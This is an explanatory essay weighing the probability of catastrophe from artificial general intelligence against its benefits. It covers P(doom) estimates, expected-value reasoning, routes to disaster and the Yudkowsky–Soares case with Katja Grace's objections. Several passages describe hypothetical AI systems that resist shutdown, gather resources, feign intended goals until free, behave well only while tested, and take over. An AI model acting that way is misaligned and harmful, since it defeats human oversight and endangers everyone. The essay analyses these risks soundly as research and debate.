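# Could artificial general intelligence cause a catastrophe, and how should a probably good outcome be weighed against that risk?

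## What is being weighed, and in what terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build both. Many people inside and outside those companies expect the result to be good, perhaps enormously good, yet put the chance of disaster between 1% and 25%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. People who hold both beliefs about AI disagree sharply over what should follow from them.

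### The statements of September 2026

That disagreement reached a mass audience in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon announced on X on Tuesday the 8th that he was leaving Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* printed most of what he wrote. He said both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that AI's own builders sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, but he gave no probability.

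The percentage came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend). Within a day he replied that Coxon was right, and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out that this was his own estimate, not a company forecast.

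Press accounts soon confused Coxon with Hubinger. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributed Hubinger's time horizon and line of work to Coxon, and NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* also described Coxon as warning about "the next decade". Coxon was describing what his colleagues believe about roughly the next four years, while Hubinger was giving his own estimate for the next ten.

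Hubinger and Coxon agree about present systems. In a follow-up quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger wrote that he thinks the risk from today's models is low. He worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own better successors. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon similarly told CNN that today's models might do a lot of damage to infrastructure but are not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity.

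Constantin (2026) recounted in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that scientists at both companies backed the warning, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". Some critics suspected the warning was marketing, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon replied that he had left two months before his equity would have vested. That answers the charge against him, but not against the colleagues who stayed. The 10% estimate could be about right whatever anyone's motives were.

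### What the numbers refer to

Two definitions of disaster recur in the debate, and an event can meet either one without meeting the other. The main forecasting studies call an event a global catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. With a world population of 8.3 billion, the figure in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that means more than 830 million deaths. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A plague that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A world in which AI systems permanently made every important decision would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died and every human lived in comfort.

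The people in that comfortable world are alive but can no longer control their own affairs, a condition usually called disempowerment. It counts as existential only if they can never recover.

P(doom) is nominally a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. As Scribner (2026) noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people who quote a figure mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. For example, Axios listed the 10% to 20% estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, next to the 25% estimate of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hinton's estimate is the chance that AI causes human extinction. When an interviewer asked Amodei for his P(doom) in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he answered that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly",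 which could include futures in which people survive.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of yet another event, "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He also wrote that most people *could* die if that happened, so the chance of those deaths also depends on how likely they are once control is lost. If the chance of losing control were 20%, say, and half of such cases ended in extinction, the chance of extinction by this route would be 10%. Someone could quote either the 20% or the 10% as a P(doom).

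Differences in wording can even produce inconsistent answers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cited a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from AI advances in general, but 10% when the question specified a loss of control over AI. The second outcome is included in the first, so it cannot be more likely.

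Deadlines do as much work as events. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, cite an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in 2022 that an AI catastrophe is more than 10% likely by 2070. Hubinger also says more than 10%, but by 2036. To compare the two, one can ask what level yearly risk would add up to a probability *P* over *n* years:

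yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

Taking both men at exactly 10%, Hubinger's ten years give about 1.05% a year and Carlsmith's 48 years about 0.22%, a nearly fivefold difference behind the same headline number. At Hubinger's rate the chance by the end of 2030, roughly Coxon's horizon, would be a little over 4%. (The risk is unlikely to be level in reality. Hubinger attaches it to a kind of AI that does not exist yet, so it should bunch up around whenever that arrives.)

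The economist Tim Harford, writing in the *Financial Times*, traced the demand for a defined event and a fixed date to Philip Tetlock, a forecasting researcher who found that many expert predictions were too vague to check. In a newer Tetlock project, AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford objects that "set a deadline and wait" is a poor way to test a prediction of human extinction.

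Amodei no longer favours giving a single figure. In an interview that Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* reported, he said that one unconditional percentage makes the future sound like a roll of the dice, when the risk is very low on some paths and higher than 10% on others. Suppose the chance of disaster were 2% on a careful path and 30% on a reckless one, and the two paths were equally likely. The overall figure would be 16%, which describes neither path and hides how much the risk depends on the choice between them.

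### The likeliest outcome and the expected value

Suppose AGI has a 95% chance of turning out well and a 5% chance of killing everyone alive, some eight billion people. The most likely outcome is that nobody dies. Expected value works differently: it is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Counting only deaths, the sum is

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 8,000,000,000 = 400,000,000 expected deaths.

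Nobody in this example thinks that 400 million people will die. The toll is either zero or eight billion, and 400 million is the average of the two, weighted by their chances. What the average is good for is pricing a change in the odds. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4% would prevent 80 million expected deaths, and it would leave the likeliest outcome exactly where it was. (A full reckoning would also credit the good outcome with the deaths it prevents.)

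A person can say without contradiction that AI will probably be fine and that it is among the most dangerous things anyone has attempted. Several leaders of AI companies talk this way. Elon Musk, who has put the risk as high as 20%, said in 2025 that "most likely it'll be good". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called himself an optimist while describing the underlying risk as "actually pretty high".

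Such risks are often called "tail risks" in the loose sense of very bad outcomes that are less likely than the expected course of events but matter because of their size. Statisticians, though, use "tail" for the far end of a distribution, and most of the 5% to 25% range lies outside it. On a bell curve, the worst 1% of outcomes starts about 2.3 standard deviations below the average, and the worst 5% starts about 1.6 below, where many people would say the tail begins. The worst 25% starts only 0.7 below, well into the body of the curve.

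Amodei paired his 25% chance of a bad outcome with a 75% chance that things go "really, really well", which suggests that the distribution of outcomes probably has two peaks with little in between, rather than a bell curve's single peak. If the bad outcome were in the tail, a planner could prepare for the ordinary case and buy some insurance against the rest, but a one-in-four chance is high enough to make the bad outcome one of the ordinary cases to prepare for.

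### Routes to catastrophe

Scribner sorts the fears into two groups: people using powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it. A finer division has five groups.

In the simplest case, a person or group misuses AI, for example to make a biological weapon or cripple the power supply. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, replied in the Scripps News report that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but that laws and supply controls keep the weapons rare.

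Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its designers did not intend and resists correction, which it could do without hating anyone. Bales and colleagues explain that resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal might seek them at humanity's expense.

War or racing between states is dangerous directly, because AI could make a nuclear conflict more likely, and indirectly, because a government or company that fears a rival will skimp on safety. Coxon describes Anthropic as "locked in a race to get there first", which is the same kind of race between companies.

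In a seizure of power by a few, the people who control the most capable systems use them to take over one or more countries. A ruler with enough obedient AI would not depend, as past dictators did, on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order.

In gradual disempowerment, people hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better, until they can no longer take back control of the decisions. This can happen without an attack. As an example of such a handover, Bales and colleagues describe armies letting AI control their drones.

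Anyone quoting a P(doom) should say which of these it covers. Hubinger's covers superintelligence produced by self-improvement. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, credits him with at least being clear, and complains that people in the field use "existential risk" to mean very different things. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, but that AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure are well worth debating. The routes also call for different remedies. Solving alignment would remove most of the danger of losing control but do little about misuse. It could make a seizure of power easier, because an aspiring dictator needs an AI that faithfully does what its owner wants.

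### Why the benefits and the dangers come together

For the most part, the AI that might transform medicine and the AI that might kill everyone are the same machine, so people cannot build one and leave the other alone. To discover a drug, a system has to predict how a molecule will behave in the human body, plan a long series of experiments, and get the use of a laboratory or persuade people to run one. Designing a plague takes the same abilities. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of AI development, told Scripps News that many people already ask AI which experiments to run in the lab, and that he finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking one of them into making a virus. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that an AI need not match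 people at everything to become "very useful or very dangerous", as long as it surpasses enough human abilities.

Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming can fairly lower their estimate of the risk, but then they also have to lower their estimate of the cures and growth that only superintelligence would bring. For example, someone might give it a 50% chance of arriving and a 5% overall chance of killing everyone. The risk if it does arrive is then 10%, which is the number to weigh against its full benefits. Using 5% instead would discount the danger, but not the benefits, for the chance that superintelligence never arrives.

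The two are only loosely tied in places, because danger depends on a system's goals as well as its abilities. According to Nolan, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say that their more powerful models also follow users' intentions better most of the time, although the lapses can do more harm. Bales and colleagues cite Eric Drexler's argument that developers can build advanced AI with no goals of its own in the relevant sense. If he is right, much of the benefit might come without the danger of losing control, though the danger of misuse would remain.

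### Four views

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others who share his view think that extinction is the most likely result of building superintelligence on the present course, and that people must therefore stop before they build it. Others expect a good outcome but think a 5%, 10% or 25% chance of catastrophe is far too high, and want developers and governments to reduce it before going further. A third group accepts that the danger is real but argues that the benefits, including the lives better medicine would save, are large enough to justify taking the risk. Sceptics such as Xing reply that probabilities like these are too weak to guide policy, which should be based on harms that people can trace and measure.

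## The view that catastrophe is the likely outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his colleague Nate Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone and consider survival unlikely. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this case, and they answer objections in an online supplement. On one page of the supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they explain that the book's title does not claim complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend, but nobody would plan on it.

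The title also leaves out some conditions, which a sympathetic *Book Review* supplied: the claim concerns superintelligence that people build under roughly present conditions, with roughly current techniques. (The reviewer agrees, but would put "probably" before "dies".)

### From training to extinction

The argument starts with how engineers train modern AI systems. They adjust an enormous set of internal numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing a goal into it, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer red barns, but it might equally come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Any of these preferences would lead it to paint the barn, and the difference would show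 only when circumstances changed.

The authors' main precedent is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. Yet when sperm and egg banks gave people the chance to have hundreds of children, hardly anyone took it. Small AI systems can similarly end up pursuing something other than what they were trained to do. In one experiment that Bales and colleagues describe, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters, and it learned to pick up shields. When they moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields.

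Yudkowsky and Soares think greater intelligence would not lead a system to notice that its goals were silly and choose better ones. They accept what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. *Orthogonality*, the supplement's defence of the thesis, uses the example of making tiny titanium cubes. A capable person who badly needed money could work out how to make vast numbers of cubes, however boring they were. Another possible mind could run the same calculations with its actions wired directly to the answers, and it would make cubes for no further reason. It might get full marks in an ethics exam without ethics influencing what it did.

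All this shows only that such minds are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* states that possible designs include nice AIs as well as AIs that make paperclips, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the thesis does not address which goals are easy to instil. A critical essay, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, criticises people for moving from "possible in theory" to "to be expected". That criticism is fair for some versions of the argument. In this version, the claim that bad goals are *likely* rests on the point about training, and the orthogonality thesis is used only to argue that we can't count on intelligence to make an AI kind.

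Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal. Bales and colleagues imagine a system whose goal is to prove theorems. Money would help it because it could hire research assistants or pay for computers. The supplement's *Instrumental Convergence* explains that even a system with no instinct for self-preservation has reason to avoid shutdown, since its goals will probably go unachieved if it is gone.

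Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI could be fatal to humans even though the sun offers much more energy than the Earth's surface. The AI can harvest both the sun and the biosphere, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. He adds that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which gives the first a reason to get rid of them. Neither reason requires malice, and *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* calls human extinction a side effect.

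The next step in the argument is that the AI would win. *AI can win a conflict against us*, an introductory article that Yudkowsky and Soares did not write, points out that humans would defeat all the world's chimpanzees even if the chimpanzees, who are physically stronger, joined forces. Nobody can say exactly how a superintelligence would beat us, just as a chess beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves. Large numbers could also help the AI, because software is easy to copy. The case does not depend on a sudden leap in ability. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote their takeover story about AIs that cannot improve themselves much until after humanity has lost control.

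### No second try

Developers have to align a system before it is powerful enough to kill them, and their methods must keep working once it is, in conditions they could never safely test. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes the book as calling this gap between before and after "the greatest and most central difficulty" in alignment.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), uses spacecraft to illustrate the difficulty. NASA's engineers knew they could not physically repair the Viking 1 lander on Mars, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to look after its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they lost the radio link they needed to correct the mistake and never heard from the lander again.

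NASA lost the Mars Observer in another way, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked into the feed lines during eleven months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had previous probes to learn from and knew the relevant physics almost perfectly, but no test on Earth would have reproduced those eleven months.

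Unlike a spacecraft, an AI may understand its situation, which complicates testing. Yudkowsky compares this to lending a man ten dollars to find out whether he can be trusted with a billion. The man may repay the ten dollars because he is waiting for the billion.

The argument depends most on the limit on retries. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of obstacles, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not claim any of them was impossible to overcome, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. Without that limit, the other steps describe a hard engineering problem of the kind people usually solve after some expensive failures.

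### Grace's objections

The most useful list of weak points in this argument comes from Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She begins with goals. Instrumental convergence is most alarming for a system that *maximises*, always taking whatever action best serves its goal, but many useful systems might not do this. Grace imagines a series of thermostats, from one that switches on the heating to one that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees, and sees no strong reason for the market to favour the extreme end. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules without looking for strange new routes to tidiness. If maximisers are hard to control, customers have a reason to avoid them, since a badly specified one would cause smaller accidents long before it caused a catastrophe. Many goals are also short-term, and gathering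 resources may not help to achieve them. Someone trying to win a timed chess game, for example, should not use up her clock raising money for better chess.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to part of this in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* They argue that a goal can be limited and still enormous, as it would be for a system content with one galaxy. They also expect a smart, *persistent* system to have messy drives rather than one tidy goal to maximise, and customers pay for persistence. In Grace's reassuring scenario, people mostly bought systems that turn inputs into outputs without trying to bring about any outcome. Companies have since moved in the opposite direction. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* describes them connecting their systems to the internet and letting them run code. Her point is somewhat weaker as a result, though a system can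 carry out long tasks without having goals for the universe at large.

Grace next disputes the claim that nearly right goals are still deadly. People's values differ, and most of us don't consider a future run according to someone else's values equivalent to extinction. A range of goals would therefore be acceptable, and she suspects that training might produce goals within it. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile because leaving out one ingredient, such as boredom, would ruin the future. Grace replies that a face without a nose looks wrong too, but AI systems that learn faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Omitting a whole feature, she argues, is a mistake people make when drawing from memory. She makes a large exception for a system that only pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue different ones.

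*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* returns to the missing ingredient, this time novelty, and describes a future in which the same best day repeats for ever. This example does little to answer Grace, and the paper concedes that the outcome is implausible. It argues more effectively that an AI could care *slightly* about people in many ways that would still end badly. The AI might preserve humans but edit them to suit its tastes, or grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world. In a *Transcript* of a question session, Yudkowsky accepted that a tiny amount of the right kind of care would spare us, but thought it as hard to instil as complete care, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 only occasionally still needs somebody to write all of Windows 11.

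An AI's goals are also harder to check than a picture of a face. Anyone can see whether the nose is there, but developers mostly see the AI's behaviour and have to guess at the goals behind it. A system can learn exactly what people mean by kindness and use that knowledge for something else. Although Grace has shown that small errors may be survivable, we still have to establish that the errors will be small.

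*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a slightly aligned AI could keep humanity alive without giving back control, much as humans would probably save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if they could do so safely and with few resources. That would make extinction less likely, but it would not make existential catastrophe less likely, because permanent loss of control also counts as one.

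Grace's other main objection is to the assumed link between intelligence and power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because of what other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of John von Neumann, one of the century's cleverest scientists, did not drastically shorten it. Today, she reports, someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. AI systems might own no property and have few allies, and humans with good AI tools might nearly keep up with them. She adds that taking over the world is an absurdly inefficient way to achieve most goals.

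Grace's objection is a good argument against a lone system, slightly smarter than a person, seizing the world in a week, but a weaker one against millions of copies working together. She thinks AI would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, and that systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could take over. Her objection mainly suggests that a takeover would be slower. That matters a great deal, because a slow loss of control gives people chances to notice and correct it, and the case for near-certain catastrophe depends on their having none.

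### Near certainty or a substantial probability

Grace concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but could not see how anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely. Bales and colleagues similarly advise reading arguments of this kind as attempts to show that their conclusion is plausible. Even someone who gave each of the five steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all five at only 59%.

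To get further, Yudkowsky and Soares need ignorance to count as bad news. They admit that nobody knows which goals training will produce, and infer that the goals will be fatal because those that leave room for flourishing humans are such a small part of all possible goals. The inference would be sound if training drew goals at random. It does not, since developers' intentions and mountains of human writing both influence the draw. The book's supplement replies that this improves the odds astronomically and still leaves them astronomically bad. That might be so, but nobody has measured either quantity. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* reads the good behaviour of current models as a sign that developers are mostly succeeding. The authors answer that a model trained to act nicely would do so whatever its goals were. If they are right, good behaviour is poor evidence of safety,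 but that does not make it evidence of danger. (Amodei objects to predicting such things from first principles at all.)

Having only one try does not establish how likely catastrophe is either. Yudkowsky's third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. Germany got around them in 1940, and France had no chance to rebuild them. A reader commenting under Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. Having a single try makes any project harder, but how much harder depends on what developers can learn from weaker systems. *A non-review* objects that the book assumes a sharp threshold between those systems and superintelligence. If abilities grow gradually, developers can use each model to partly prepare for the next.

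Yudkowsky answers that the French had rehearsed too, and that they had drawn confident but wrong lessons from the First World War. He allows that people will learn something from weaker AI, but denies that it will be enough. His examples make that easy to believe, but they cannot show how much learning would be enough. He also says that most space probes succeed, though he adds that NASA understands space far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI. His argument supports a substantial probability of catastrophe, quite possibly higher than the 10% or 25% that AI executives and researchers quote, but not near certainty.

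Catastrophe is possible even if the whole chain of argument is wrong. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the deeper danger is the power superintelligence would give whoever used it. It might discover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology capable of ending humanity, and even a perfectly obedient AI could give it to a doomsday cult.

### How near certainty changes the weighing

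Suppose *p* is the chance of disaster, *B* the gain if superintelligence goes well and *L* the loss if it does not, both measured against never building it. On expected value, building is worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, or *B*/*L* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

For the gamble to be worth taking on average, the gain has to be more than one ninth of the loss at a 10% risk, more than the loss at 50%, over 19 times the loss at 95%, and over 99 times at 99%. Curing any number of diseases is unlikely to be a large enough gain at 95% or 99% when the loss is everyone alive and everything they might have gone on to do.

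A large enough *B* would still pass the test in principle. But Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban because they see the choice as one between building superintelligence now and building it once people know how to do it safely. Say the chance of a good outcome is 5% now and would be 50% after some decades of research. The expected benefit is then 0.05 × *B* from building now and 0.5 × *B* from waiting. Waiting is ten times better however large *B* is, so a larger *B* doesn't strengthen the case for hurrying. Only harm from the delay itself can strengthen it, such as the deaths of people whom earlier medicine would have saved.

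The losses from delay become important when the odds are less extreme. If the chance of a good outcome were 70% now and 80% later, waiting would raise the expected benefit by only about 14%, and fairly modest losses from the delay could cancel that gain.

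## The view that a good outcome is likely but the risk is too high

If the alternative to a good outcome is that everyone dies, raising the chance of a good outcome from 70% to 80% prevents 800 million expected deaths and makes the benefits more likely. Many people who expect AI to turn out well care mostly about those deaths. They think developers have a duty to reduce the risk even if catastrophe isn't the likely result.

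### A taxi and a drawbridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks you to imagine riding in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. No sane person would accept the offer, even though you would most likely all arrive early.

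Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then about to release GPT-5. Häggström admits that the cases differ. With AI, nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe, the possible gains and losses are both vastly larger, and Altman has not asked the people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

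That is doubtful when it comes to the size of the gains. The taxi case is easy because five minutes are worth so little. A passenger with 40 years left to live has about 4.2 million five-minute stretches ahead of her, so if she values them equally, the jump is worthwhile only if the risk of death is below one in 4.2 million. If she will die unless she reaches a hospital in the next ten minutes, a 1% risk looks worth taking. Häggström is surely right that one new chatbot is not worth a 1% risk to eight billion people, but it is harder to say whether superintelligence would be.

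Häggström puts the present risk well above 10%, but the taxi argument does not depend on a risk that high, and people who are much more optimistic accept some form of its conclusion. Amodei, who gave AI a 75% chance of going really well, signed a 2026 statement that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted in his newsletter. The signatories wrote that AI could help create a "dramatically better future" but that this is not guaranteed, and they asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research.

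Others act without settling on a probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) explained why he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. He does not know how worried he ought to be, but he reasons that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million expected lives.

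In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) objects, as Amodei does, to quoting a single "probability of doom". He kept hearing people at AI companies use the phrase as if their own choices made no difference.

### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

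Aaronson's main reason for accepting the 2% risk was curiosity. He wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, how gravity fits with quantum mechanics, and why there is anything at all. Häggström instead says that Aaronson accepts the risk because AI might save humanity from its many other dangers. Aaronson did raise that hope in the same essay, but he left it out of the definition.

If AI lowered the risk of extinction from war, pandemics and other causes by more than 2 percentage points, someone who cared only about survival should accept a 2% risk from AI, because extinction would become less likely overall. But curiosity gives that person no reason to accept any risk, and acting on it would mean gambling with the lives of billions of people for answers that many of them never asked for.

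The Faust parameter was the highest risk Aaronson would accept, but some readers took it for his estimate of the danger. He gave that estimate separately in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at also about 2%. He thought the race had a similar or even higher chance of playing a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

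Aaronson has since received some of his answers. In November 2026 Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, as he reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Within days Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic cousin of P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in his own field. He was already alarmed by then, having written in September, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that he himself had been wrong. After the November proofs, he wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) that he hoped the "terrifying rollercoaster" would end in a world he and his children would be glad to live in.

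The proofs also reduce what people could gain from further risk, because people already have these answers from systems that did not cause a catastrophe. Unless the remaining answers are the ones a person most wanted, her Faust parameter (the highest risk of catastrophe she would accept in exchange for answers) should fall as fewer answers remain.

Häggström declines to say what level of risk he would accept, except that it is far below the present risk and far above 10⁻³⁰, his example of a risk too small to bother about. That is enough for his conclusion, because he thinks the present risk exceeds 10%, but it doesn't help someone who puts the risk at 0.1%. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk from AI that threatens the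 species. The comparison is a weak basis for a limit, though, because it leaves out AI's possible benefits.

### One release after another

Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model separately. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When each release carries an independent risk *r*, the chance of catastrophe over *n* releases is

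1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

At 2% per release, 35 releases bring the total to 50.7%. To keep the total down to 2%, each of the 35 would have to carry a risk below 0.058%, or about one in 1,700. Several companies would have to share that allowance, and at present none of them is responsible for the sum. (Aaronson's definition avoids the problem, since it covers the whole bargain rather than a single product.)

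Releases are not independent, however. A new model usually inherits most of its methods and safeguards from earlier ones, so if those are sound for one release, they are probably sound for the next. Suppose there is a 50% chance that present methods are sound and every release is harmless, and a 50% chance that they are unsound and each release carries a 4% risk. The first release still carries a 2% risk, but the chance of catastrophe over 35 releases falls to 38%. If all 35 pass safely, the risk from the next one drops to about 0.8%. In the extreme case, any flaw would kill everyone at the first release, so 35 releases are no more dangerous than one.

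This is less reassuring because the releases differ. Companies release a new model largely because it can do more than the old ones, and a weak system's good record is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave.

Survival can also be misleading evidence of safety. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives an example from the debate over particle colliders. Physicists had argued that colliders could not destroy the Earth because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still here. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone able to examine this record must live on a planet that survived, however dangerous the collisions are. In the same way, people can only look back on AI releases that did not cause extinction.

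Smaller accidents are a better test because people survive to count them. Ord and colleagues recommend checking an estimate of a great disaster against the smaller, more common ones that the same theory predicts. A long run of releases with very few serious accidents would be good evidence of safety, but many near misses would be a warning even if everyone survived.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

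Häggström finds one striking precedent for risking everything on the planet. During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air. They feared that the heat could make nitrogen nuclei react with one another, releasing more heat that might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere.

Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and a colleague compared the energy the reactions would produce with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The calculated losses were larger at every temperature, even on assumptions that deliberately exaggerated the danger. They concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely to start. But they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

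Häggström infers that the people in charge went ahead with the first test, in July 1945, without knowing that it was safe. But he dates the report to 1946, so its last sentence is poor evidence of what they believed before the test. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, said in a 1991 interview that Konopinski's work had put the question "really at rest". The interview is quoted by undefined314, a user of Physics Forums.

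Arthur Compton, another of the project's leaders, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. Whether or not the calculation was sound, Aaronson's 2% is more than 6,000 times the risk that Compton reportedly said he would accept.

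The physicists probably had good reason for confidence. They could write down the reaction they feared, exaggerate every uncertain quantity and still get a safe answer. AI developers can't do a comparable calculation. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and that more research was needed.

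Even a very good calculation can only offer so much reassurance. As Ord and colleagues explain, it gives the probability of a catastrophe *on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, but if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the overall risk about a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering that figure would hardly help, because the overall risk would still be at least one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts how a physicist spoke of probabilities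 below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

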